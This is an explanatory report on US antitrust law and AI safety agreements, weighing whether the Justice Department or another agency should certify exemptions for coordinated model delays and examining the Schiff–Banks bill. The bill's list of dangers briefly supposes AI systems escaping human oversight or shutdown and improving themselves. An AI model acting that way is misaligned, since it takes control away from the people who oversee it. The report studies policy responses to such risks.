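# Which federal agency should certify antitrust exemptions for AI safety agreements

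## What certifying an antitrust exemption means and why AI developers want one

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, the conduct of dominant companies, and mergers. The main American rule on agreements between competitors is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the other companies that build the most capable AI models compete for the same customers, so section 1 applies to their agreements with one another, including those about safety. An AI safety agreement is an agreement between competing AI developers that aims to reduce a danger from AI. Such agreements can range from passing on a report of a security flaw to jointly promising to stop training larger models.

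Congress can remove the legal risk by passing an antitrust exemption, a statutory rule that certain conduct does not break the antitrust laws, even if it otherwise might, as long as the companies meet stated conditions. The statute can let companies judge for themselves whether an agreement meets those conditions and defend that judgment in court if anyone sues. Or it can require certification, a government decision, made before the companies act, that the agreement qualifies. The agency or official that makes this decision is the certifier. As of early December 2026, Congress appears to have passed no exemption for AI safety agreements. The main proposal, the Schiff–Banks bill of July 2026, would have companies notify the Justice Department but would not give any agency the power to certify.

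### What section 1 forbids and who enforces it

A case under section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. A developer that shelves a model because of alarming results in its own tests has broken no antitrust rule, even if its rivals shelve theirs the following week, because courts do not treat parallel behavior alone as a conspiracy. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Nicholas Felstead, 2025) starts its analysis of AI safety agreements from this point, and much of its later argument depends on it.

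Once a plaintiff has shown an agreement, the court usually applies one of two tests. Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors are illegal regardless of their effects or the companies' reasons for making them. Price fixing is the standard example, and agreements to divide up a market or restrict output normally get the same treatment. Under the rule of reason, which governs most antitrust cases, the court weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Other benefits don't count, which matters a good deal for safety agreements.

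Four kinds of plaintiffs can bring antitrust cases. The Justice Department sues through its Antitrust Division and is the only one that can bring criminal charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil cases. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own state's antitrust law. Private plaintiffs, meaning customers or other businesses, can sue for treble damages, which are three times what the violation cost them, and they bring most antitrust suits. Even if the Justice Department decides not to sue a company, the others still can.

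### AI safety agreements from low risk to high

Felstead lists seven forms of collaboration between AI developers, which sort fairly naturally into four groups.

Sharing incident reports carries the least legal risk. One developer tells the others about a failure or near miss so that they can check their own models for the same fault. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing arrangement in March 2025, though it has published few details. The legal danger comes from including release dates, price plans or customer data, which help competitors coordinate and make a safety exchange start to look like collusion. The Justice Department and the FTC made this distinction for cyber threats in 2014, saying in a joint statement that sharing technical threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Brookings'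 *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) applies the same reasoning to AI.

Joint testing goes further because developers have to give one another access to their models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal evaluations on the other's models. They tested only models already on the market, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulatory scrutiny may be one reason. Finding a dangerous ability is most useful before release, but a competitor with access to an unreleased model also learns something about what its rival plans to release and when. Pooling computing power for safety research and building test models together raise similar issues.

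Common standards are shared rules for evaluating models, choosing safeguards or managing risk. For example, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Standards like these leave each company free to decide what it sells. The antitrust risk grows if the largest developers write a standard that smaller ones cannot afford to meet, or if the standard determines when a model may go on sale.

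For these three groups, the law is probably more lenient than companies fear. Felstead thinks most such collaboration would survive under the rule of reason. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a practicing lawyer, also finds more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But these are commentators' views, and a company's lawyers have to plan for the possibility that a court will disagree. The Supreme Court warned in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* that cautious businesses may avoid good conduct that is close to what the law forbids.

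The fourth group is coordinated delay, in which competing developers agree to postpone or limit the training, testing or release of AI models. The fear is much better founded for these agreements.

### Why coordinated delay is the hard case

An agreement to hold back products is, in form, an agreement to restrict output, and the Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements under the per se rule. How close an agreed delay comes to a per se violation depends on its design. The most developed design is a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, evaluators test each advanced model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models, the other developers learn of the failure and stop comparable work, and everyone resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

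Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause by AI developers, and Felstead goes through the legal risk of each. In the first, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure, with no promise to the others, so there is no agreement and little legal risk. In the second, the developers sign a contract to pause together, and they risk a court holding it illegal per se. In the third, each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor, who runs the tests and tells everyone when to stop. This is easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's failed test still takes another company's product off the market. In the fourth, a law orders the pause, and obeying it is not a conspiracy.

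Pausing alone is the safest design in court but the least likely to work, because a developer that stops alone mostly just loses its place to a rival. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defecting would make a pause hold, but would also prove to a court that competitors had made an agreement and what its terms were.

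Felstead thinks developers might be able to defend a pause run by an independent auditor under the rule of reason, using an argument from the *NCAA* case. The Court declined to apply the per se rule there because a sports league cannot exist unless the teams agree on some rules. The analogy looks weak, because developers have released models for years without any agreement on timing.

Even the rule of reason may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The association was arguing that competition itself was dangerous, which a court cannot accept without second-guessing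 Congress. A coordinated delay rests on much the same argument. Treating safety as a form of product quality would not obviously save it, since the engineers tried that too. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product. Developers are unlikely to want to spend years in litigation to find out whether a court would be.

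In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. He conceded that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days after the essay, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption. A day later OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, asking for treble damages and an injunction. They argue that a slowdown hurts people who pay for subscriptions, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says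 Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

The plaintiffs have no leaked emails and do not claim that the safety worries are fake. They rely on public statements, and still have to show that these amount to an agreement. They cite the talk of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. So a developer that asks in public whether it may cooperate can have that question used against it in a lawsuit, even if no government agency acts.

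### Who wants an exemption and who distrusts the request

Amodei argues that AI capabilities are improving faster than the means of controlling them, and that developers could make good use of extra time. A company that slows down alone loses customers and perhaps its lead, so each would like to know that the others will slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, and asked for legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems building their own successors. If Congress passed such limits, developers would need no exemption to obey them. An exemption matters for whatever the law leaves to voluntary agreement, which is currently nearly everything.

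By October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Some senators, however, tried to attach an exemption to defense legislation (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

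For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust specialists about coordinated slowdowns. They too mostly rejected a statutory exemption, though many wanted the agencies to give guidance. One recalled how often industries have used safety as a pretext for standards that shut out competition. The Chamber doesn't say how many gave each answer, so this is only a general impression of expert opinion.

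Outsiders will find it hard to tell why a developer wants an exemption. A slowdown benefits whoever is ahead when it starts, and a developer trying to protect its lead would make much the same request as one sincerely worried about safety. This is the best reason to have someone review each agreement before it takes effect, and it is also a reason to care who does the review.

### Four things government can offer

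General guidance is the lightest form of assurance. Agencies publish a statement of how they will analyze a type of conduct, as the Justice Department and the FTC did in 2000 with their guidelines on collaborations among competitors. Those guidelines included "safety zones", for instance for collaborators with a combined market share of no more than 20%, or for joint research that at least three other independent efforts could replace. The leading AI developers would struggle to qualify for either. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and opened a joint inquiry into the subject in 2026. Such guidance does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs, and it leaves the agencies considerable discretion. A company that relies on it is still liable if its conduct turns out to be illegal.

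A business review letter is more specific because it addresses one agreement. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which can reply that it has no present intention to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favorable letter covers only the department's present intentions, which may change, and it does not bind private plaintiffs. Felstead suspects that developers have avoided asking for letters because, if the department declined to answer, it would know about the plan and they would be worse off than if they had never asked. Here too, the companies carry most of the risk of error, although a favorable letter makes a federal case much less likely.

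Congress can write an antitrust exemption that companies claim for themselves. The statute describes the protected conduct, the companies decide that theirs fits, and a court checks only if somebody sues. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created such an exemption for companies that exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The Law Reform Institute drafted a similar rule for AI in 2025, with a carve-out that would let the Justice Department and the FTC seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct. Such an exemption binds private plaintiffs as well as federal enforcers, but if a court finds that the companies' conduct falls outside it, the Sherman Act applies and they could owe treble damages. If Congress drafts the exemption too loosely, companies could collude at their customers' expense without anyone having reviewed the agreement.

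The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives weaker protection. Research ventures that file a notice with the Justice Department and the FTC can limit their liability to actual damages, and courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason. The act would probably cover much joint testing, but not coordinated delay, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it so that developers could pause in response to a specific danger, through a process that is "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable".

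An exemption that needs certification names an agency to decide whether an agreement qualifies. The developers submit their agreement, the certifier approves it, refuses it or attaches conditions, and a court then has to respect the approval as long as the companies keep to its terms. Depending on how Congress writes the statute, a certificate could bind the Justice Department, the FTC and private plaintiffs. The nearest thing in existing law is an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which needs the president's approval and gives companies a limited antitrust defense. Certification moves most of the risk of error from the companies to the public. If the certifier approves a cartel by mistake, customers cannot recover their losses. If it refuses a delay that was needed for safety, everyone is exposed to the danger. The companies might accept the paperwork because certification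 gives them legal certainty.

### A 60-day delay

Suppose three developers find that their next models give serious help with cyberattacks, and agree to hold all three back for 60 days. Under current law, this is about as exposed to antitrust liability as a safety agreement can be, because competitors are agreeing on when to release their products. The 2015 cybersecurity statute might cover sharing the test results, but it is much harder to argue that it covers the delay. If Congress had created an exemption for agreements like this one, the developers could apply for a certificate, and the certifier would have to decide whether their agreement qualified.

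The certifier would first assess the danger. "Serious help" could mean that a beginner can now break into a hospital network, or that a professional saves a few hours. The certifier needs to know what the tests measured, who ran them, and how much the new models add to what attackers can already get elsewhere. It also has to ask what the 60 days are for. Developers might need the time to build safeguards, or to let software companies fix the flaws that the models found. If a fourth developer plans to release an equally capable model next week, the delay may achieve little.

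The agreement also reduces competition. Customers wait two more months for better models, including customers who would have used them to defend their own networks. If one of the three developers was well ahead, the agreement takes away its lead and protects the other two from a quarter of weak sales. If all three were running late, the agreement lets them present their lateness as a safety measure. The developers also have to discuss release dates to plan the delay, and they will still have that information after the 60 days end.

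Each developer could have held its model back alone, so the certifier must also judge whether the agreement adds anything. It might prefer narrower terms, such as early access for security teams or a release with the hacking abilities switched off. Someone has to check that all three comply, and decide what happens if one of them fixes its model on day 20 or if all three ask on day 59 for another 60 days.

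The certifier must then weigh the danger against the lost competition, though the two have no common unit. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce canvass objected that such weighing is beyond the remit and expertise of the antitrust agencies and arguably barred by the *Professional Engineers* decision. Congress could remove the legal bar by writing the weighing into a statute, but that would not give the agencies the expertise. There is also little time, and a certifier that takes 60 days will decide too late. Meanwhile, each developer can lawfully wait on its own, but with no assurance that the other two are waiting as well.

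Five criteria help in comparing the candidate agencies. Expertise is the ability to judge both the danger from a model and the loss of competition from an agreement about it. Independence is the legal protection of the officials who decide, especially against being fired by a president who dislikes the result. Political control is how easily the White House or members of Congress could, in practice, steer a particular certificate toward a friend or away from a critic. Capture is an agency's drift toward serving the industry it oversees, and the daily contact with developers that builds expertise can contribute to it. Fit with existing AI oversight is how much of the work the agency already does, such as testing models or handling incident reports, and how compatible its certificates would be with other agencies' rules.

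## The case for having no certifier

A certifier that takes 60 days to rule on a 60-day delay is little help, and two groups that otherwise agree on almost nothing would rather not have one. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, want an exemption that developers claim for themselves and defend in court if sued. Senior officials in the Trump administration, some critics of the industry and most of the antitrust specialists the Chamber of Commerce asked want no exemption at all, so there would be nothing to certify.

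### How the Schiff–Banks bill works

The bill, formally the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists six dangers from AI, and companies can use the exemption only for dealing with one of them:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea stealing, copying or weaponizing AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
- AI giving substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
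- AI disrupting critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health
- people losing much of their ability to oversee, restrict or shut down an AI system
- AI improving itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- outsiders gaining unauthorized access to AI, if that creates a substantial risk of any of the above or serves one of the four countries

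Many familiar worries about AI fall outside the exemption. For example, two companies that agreed to delay a companion chatbot until it was safer for teenagers would get no antitrust protection.

Companies can exchange information or practical help about a listed danger without notifying anyone. They must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the danger, which allows other purposes only if they are insubstantial. A company that receives information must use it for security and have internal controls that limit other uses. This part of the exemption does not cover price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or swapping price and cost data.

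Before a coordinated delay begins, the companies must also send a written notice to the Assistant Attorney General who leads the Antitrust Division, describing the specific danger and the scope of the restriction. They don't have to wait for a reply, and the Division has no power to approve the plan or change its terms. The three developers planning a 60-day hold could file their notice and start the same day. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

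The Justice Department must keep the notice secret, even from anyone who requests it under the Freedom of Information Act, so customers, smaller rivals and state attorneys general might never learn that the delay exists. The department may use the notice only in connection with an injunction. Read strictly, that limit would stop it from using the notice in a criminal case, or from giving it to the government's own AI testers for any purpose except preparing an injunction.

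If someone sues, the exemption is an affirmative defense, so the accused company must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a listed danger. If it fails, ordinary antitrust law applies, including treble damages.

The Attorney General can still get an injunction if the companies cannot prove their defense, or if the agreement, however sincere, is reasonably likely to increase the overall danger from AI. For instance, three careful developers might hold back while a careless fourth takes their customers. It is unclear whether Justice Department lawyers could prove that an agreement was likely to increase the danger. An injunction on this second ground would require the companies to stop, but they would not owe damages for what they had already done.

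Once the companies have proved their defense, a court can't issue an injunction on the ground of lost competition. A sincere delay that doesn't add to the danger is lawful no matter how much it harms customers or how little it improves safety. So nobody weighs the danger against the lost competition, which is the hardest part of a certifier's job. The court examines the companies' motives instead. Courts have plenty of practice at that, but a sincere agreement can still do more harm than good.

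### Three drafts in five weeks

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered the first of the three versions on June 18, 2026, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The Congressional Record (2026) for July 13 contains a similar amendment that Schiff and Banks then submitted to the Senate's annual defense bill. The stand-alone bill followed on July 23, sponsored in the House by Latta and Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat.

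| | House amendment, June 18 | Senate amendment, July 13 | Schiff–Banks bill, July 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives notice of a delay | Attorney General and FTC | Attorney General | Assistant Attorney General for antitrust |
| What the delay clause protects | Exchanging information or help in order to coordinate a delay | The same | Coordinating a delay or agreeing to one |
| What removes the protection | The Attorney General or the FTC determines that the companies are acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive | The Attorney General determines the same | The companies fail to prove their defense; for injunctions only, the Attorney General shows that the danger from AI is likely to rise |

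The most important change, shown in the bottom row, is who can take the exemption away. Under the two amendments, an official could do so after the companies had acted on it, simply by determining that they were in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The companies might then have faced treble damages for a delay that looked exempt when it began. They would have had the main drawback of a certifier, an official who can refuse them, without getting a certificate. The July 23 bill leaves the decision to a judge.

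The bill also protects agreements to delay. The amendments protected only the exchange of "information or assistance" for coordinating a delay, so a plaintiff could have argued that the exemption covered the talks but not the delay itself.

The texts don't explain why the FTC was dropped, and no sponsor appears to have done so either. The reason may be that a single recipient is simpler, but that is a guess. Latta, who included the FTC in June, sponsors the July bill without it. Under that bill, the FTC could still sue over a coordinated delay, and the companies would have to prove the same defense. But the Justice Department could use the notice only for its own injunctions, so the FTC might have to learn about the delay from press reports.

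### The argument from speed

The fullest case for the bill is Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in Just Security. They are not neutral, because they wrote an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill.

Opponents of a certifier argue mainly that AI security can't wait for legal review. A researcher who finds a flaw that probably affects rival models may need to call someone at the other company that day. At present, the company's lawyers must first do an antitrust analysis that depends heavily on the facts, and a busy researcher may decide not to bother. A business review letter from the Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the FTC takes even longer, often months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act doesn't help much either, because its notice procedure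 is designed for formal ventures rather than quick exchanges between engineers.

Their best example is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed signs that Chinese labs do this to their models on an industrial scale. Each company sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, so sharing what they see would help. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it at all. He also said that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six, partly because of distillation.

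This is good evidence that lawyers are nervous, though much of what worries them is probably already legal. Technical signs of an attack are the kind of information the antitrust agencies have long said companies may share. If the companies also agreed to cut off the same customers, that could look like a boycott, which the bill's information-sharing exemption excludes. They might be able to treat the agreement as a joint limit on the use of their models, but then they would have to file a notice.

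Schnabel and Crane want the exemption to cover delays for similar reasons. A developer might first release a powerful model only to trusted partners, partly to make it harder to distill. That achieves little if a rival sells an equally good model to everyone. Or several developers might be willing to give the government more than the 30 days of early access requested in a recent executive order, but none wants to be the only one waiting. An agreement could solve both problems, but competitors would be agreeing on when to release their products.

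The argument that certification is too slow is much stronger for sharing information than for delays. Even for sharing, it mostly applies to a certifier that approves every exchange individually. A certifier could instead approve a sharing program once, with rules about what the companies may exchange, and researchers could then share information without further approval. A coordinated delay already takes time to arrange, since the companies have to settle which models it covers, how long it lasts and who checks compliance. If they can spend two weeks negotiating, they can probably wait a few more days for an official to review the agreement, as long as the statute sets a deadline for an answer.

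### The cybersecurity precedent

Schnabel and Crane rely heavily on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has no certifier. The antitrust agencies' joint statement on cyber threats had left companies too uncertain, and Congress passed the act 20 months later. The Schiff–Banks bill reuses the act's central sentence almost word for word. Schnabel and Crane concede that the act may not have changed much about what was legal, but they credit it with making companies far more certain of their legal position. They give no figures on whether companies then shared more information.

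The 2015 act is a precedent for only half of the bill. Federal enforcers already regarded sharing information about cyber threats as lawful in 2014, so Congress was mostly writing their view into a statute. Enforcers have no such view of coordinated delays, and the case law suggests that an exemption for delays would permit conduct that courts might well condemn. The 2015 act covers sharing and assistance and has no equivalent exemption. Whatever success it had is therefore weak evidence of whether companies can be trusted to judge for themselves when they may stop competing.

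The 2015 act's future has also become less certain. Congress wrote it to expire at the end of September 2025, let it lapse, and revived it that November for about eleven weeks. Later extensions seem to have carried it to September 30, 2026, and it is unclear whether it is in force now. Companies that rely on it have spent more than a year unsure how long it would protect them. An AI exemption with an expiry date could create the same uncertainty.

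### Where the bill stands

The sponsors tried the defense bill first, since Congress passes one every year. Gold reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in it earlier in 2026, but the provision does not seem to have survived the negotiations. The July 13 amendment carries the note "ordered to lie on the table", which means that senators could call it up later. There is no sign that they did. The stand-alone bill was still a proposal in early December, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it.

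The politics have become harder since July. The bill began as a bipartisan security measure, and its supporters prominently cited Chinese distillation. After Amodei's September essay, the public argument turned to whether the richest AI companies should be allowed to slow down together.

### The case against any exemption

On September 15, days after the essay appeared, FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson told an audience at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once. He said the regulations would be "barriers to entry" that protect companies already in the market, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and added that President Trump would set the government's AI policy.

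Ferguson objects to combining an antitrust exemption with strict regulation. If the leading developers delay their models voluntarily, companies outside the agreement get a chance to catch up, which a cartel would want to prevent. A delay protects the leaders only if something else, such as a costly licensing rule, holds newcomers back. The Schiff–Banks bill contains no such rule, and small companies could use its exemption too. Ferguson's warning therefore applies better to the companies' wider lobbying than to this bill, though it would apply with more force if Congress passed the exemption alongside strict regulation.

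Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent testified to the House Financial Services Committee on the same day. Bracken (2026), in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, reports that Bessent urged both houses not to consider "a waiver on liability", arguing that the best safeguard is to hold developers responsible for what they build. But most of his testimony opposed a waiver of liability for harm, which the Schiff–Banks bill does not grant. Amodei had asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and an antitrust waiver would leave a developer just as liable to anyone its model harmed. The confusion is understandable, because OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI.

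A week later, Bessent made a better argument, telling CNBC that the labs "can slow down any time they want to" (quoted in Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). An Anthropic safety researcher had recently put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at up to 10%, and Bessent found it absurd for an industry that talks this way to ask the government for a shield. A company that believed that estimate would presumably stop regardless of what its rivals did. The usual reply is that stopping alone barely reduces the danger if everyone else carries on, which is fair but also convenient for a company that would rather not stop.

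Others have put the same suspicion more bluntly, including the administration, which alleged "moat-digging", according to Law360. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse, but they do not oppose safety talks in principle. They propose a way to structure the talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

The antitrust specialists who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November focused more on Congress than on motives. One expected a statutory exemption to reflect short-term politics and become outdated as the technology changed, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. Another thought the existing rules could handle the problem with business review letters, but wished for more confidence in today's antitrust agencies. A third wanted the agencies to answer requests promptly. At least one contributor, however, accepted an exemption or guidance for explicit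 coordination, fearing a slippery slope without it.

The ease of withdrawing guidance is also a drawback for companies. The agencies withdrew their collaboration guidelines in 2024 and have issued nothing on AI security since. Guidance also leaves companies open to private lawsuits, though that may not matter much for sharing information or testing models together. For those activities, the specialists are probably right that prompt guidance would mostly be enough.

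Without an exemption, companies can coordinate a delay only if a law orders it. One of the Chamber's contributors accepts this and calls for regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers have shown they lack the incentive to keep AI safe. The administration's position is harder to defend. According to Pringle, Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. With neither an exemption nor a rule, each company could only slow down by itself, which the companies say they cannot do.

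### Whether a defense at trial is enough

If the Schiff–Banks bill were law and a customer sued the three developers over their 60-day hold, the companies could not end the case by showing the judge their notice, because they would also have to prove why they acted. Motive is a question of fact, and a judge would rarely decide it before the customer had read the companies' internal messages about their release plans. By then the companies would have spent a great deal on lawyers.

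The exclusive-purpose test makes the outcome hard to predict, since companies rarely act for only one reason. If a manager at one developer wrote that the extra weeks would also help to fix a slow product, the plaintiffs would argue that this was more than an insubstantial purpose. They could also quote Amodei, who wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In context he seems to mean that no developer should fall behind for being careful, but a plaintiff's lawyer would present the phrase as evidence of a commercial purpose.

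Each company's legal risk also depends on its partners. Under existing antitrust law, any member of an illegal agreement can owe the full trebled damages, with no right to make the others pay their share. The bill requires each company to prove that it acted in good faith, but doesn't settle what happens to two sincere developers if the third joined because its model was behind schedule. A cautious lawyer would want to know a good deal about the rival's schedule before signing, but competitors shouldn't exchange that kind of information.

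Even so, the bill would be a large improvement for companies with a good case. Today a developer accused of a per se violation can't defend itself by showing that the delay was for safety. Under the bill, an alarming test result, a short delay and clean internal records would make a respectable defense, and some plaintiffs' lawyers would look for easier cases. The consumers suing in *Buist v. Anthropic* do not dispute that the safety worries are sincere, so their case would have been much weaker if the bill had been in force and the companies had filed a notice.

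A defense at trial is probably enough for information sharing. Lawfare notes that the mere perception that enforcers might act can deter a risk-averse company. A statute that plainly covers the conduct would do a lot to change that perception, even if few companies ever had to rely on it in court. A defense is probably enough for joint testing too, since the bill's definition of "assistance" includes software, data and staff.

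Without certification, giving notice and relying on a legal defense probably wouldn't be enough to reassure the most cautious companies about a coordinated delay. Plaintiffs might struggle to value a model that hadn't yet been sold, but they could seek triple damages on behalf of every subscriber. The notice would also show that competitors had agreed to restrict their products, so if the defense failed, the companies would have helped to prove the case against them. Bolder companies might go ahead anyway. By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for weeks without an exemption, although holding back a finished model is a much bigger step than talking. Schnabel and Crane accept that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also prevent cooperation, and changing antitrust law wouldn't remove those obstacles.

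If the Antitrust Division received a notice and did nothing, the companies might be reassured, but its silence would have no legal effect. A later Attorney General or any customer could still sue. Congress could fix this with little loss of speed, for example by giving the Division ten days to object and barring damages for any delay that went ahead without an objection. But an official would then be deciding which agreements qualify, so the bill would have a certifier. The Assistant Attorney General is the obvious first candidate because he or she would already be reading the notices.

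## The case for the Justice Department

The main risk to customers from an exemption is that companies will pass off a cartel as a safety agreement. The best reason to make the Antitrust Division the certifier is that it knows cartels better than anyone else in government. Choosing it would also be convenient, because Congress would only need to add a few lines to the Schiff–Banks bill.

### What the Division does well

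Three developers planning a 60-day hold have to discuss release dates, and that discussion could easily turn to prices. The Antitrust Division's lawyers routinely investigate such conversations. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a law firm bulletin, reports that they won a bid-rigging conviction in the third quarter of 2026, which a Division official called its fourth criminal jury win in a row. They also obtained the first guilty plea in an investigation of rigged bids in the cattle-insemination business.

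Some of the Antitrust Division's recent work is closer to what an AI certifier would do. The Division sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords, for using rival landlords' private data. The proposed settlement would let the software base its recommendations on a landlord's own records or public data, but not on competitors' confidential data. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that usually favors lighter antitrust enforcement, approves of that distinction. A certifier would have to make a similar one between test results, which developers may need to share, and launch plans, which they mostly don't.

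The Division could also act against companies that abused a certificate. It can ask a court to stop them, and it alone can bring criminal charges, which carry up to ten years in prison for individuals. Its leniency program lets the first company that reports a cartel escape prosecution if it cooperates. If the three developers began to swap price plans, each would have a strong reason to report the other two first. Any other certifier would have to refer a criminal case to the Justice Department, which could decline to prosecute.

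The Division also has experience with AI. Gail Slater, who then led it, cited its monopoly case against Google's search business in a speech about keeping AI markets competitive. Her acting successor, Omeed Assefi, said in April 2026 that his staff discussed information sharing and collaboration by AI companies "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. The department also plays a small role in an existing exemption, because a section 708 agreement can't take effect until the Attorney General finds that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose.

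### How a business review letter works

The Antitrust Division's nearest equivalent to certification is the business review letter. Companies write to the Assistant Attorney General before they act, because the Division reviews only proposed conduct. Under the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, they must make "full and true disclosure", including every operative document and a detailed account of any oral side agreements. The Division can ask for more information and investigate on its own. Its letter covers only the companies that joined the request, so a developer that joined the agreement later would have to apply too.

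The Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* lists what companies can send at the start to speed up reviews of joint ventures and information exchanges, the two most common subjects. Members of a joint venture supply market shares, their ten largest customers, the names of firms that might enter the market within two years, and two years of business plans for the products involved. Companies that want to exchange information supply a sample of it and describe the safeguards against leaking one firm's secrets to another. They also provide documents that discuss whether the plan is legal.

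These are good questions for finding a cartel, but none of them is about how dangerous anything is. The closest is a request to describe "business synergies, efficiencies or other benefits". An agreement only to delay a release also doesn't fit either list very well.

The Division can change its mind after issuing a favorable letter, but it says it has never brought a criminal case after giving one to companies that had disclosed everything. That record would reassure an executive worried about prison. But the Division could still bring a civil suit, and a favorable letter would not have stopped the consumers in *Buist v. Anthropic* from filing the same complaint.

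Asking the Division also carries a risk of disclosure. When it answers, it puts the request and its reply in a public file, and it adds the supporting material within 30 days. Companies can ask it to withhold documents for longer if they specify the documents, the period and the harm that disclosure would do. If developers asked about a coordinated delay in releasing a model, the supporting material might include a report on how the model breaks into hospital networks. The procedure allows limits on disclosure in the national interest, which would presumably cover such a report, but developers would want to be sure before they applied.

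Companies can withdraw a request at any time, but the Division may keep their documents and use them "for all governmental purposes". Felstead's suspicion that developers are afraid to ask therefore seems reasonable. A request becomes public only once the Division acts on it, so an AI developer may already have made one without outsiders knowing.

### How long a letter takes

If companies send everything on the list, the Division tries to answer within 60 to 90 days, which it describes as a target, not a deadline. In practice it has usually taken three to six months, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). Lathrop GPM, another law firm, found that answers took from nearly three months to close to a year between 2015 and the pandemic. At any of these speeds, a 60-day hold would end before the Division ruled on it.

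The Division can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2020, it and the FTC said they would aim to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. The first letter came out 11 days after the announcement and went to five medical suppliers working with federal emergency officials to find and distribute masks and other protective equipment. The Department of Justice's *Business Reviews* page from that year also lists an expedited procedure for hurricanes.

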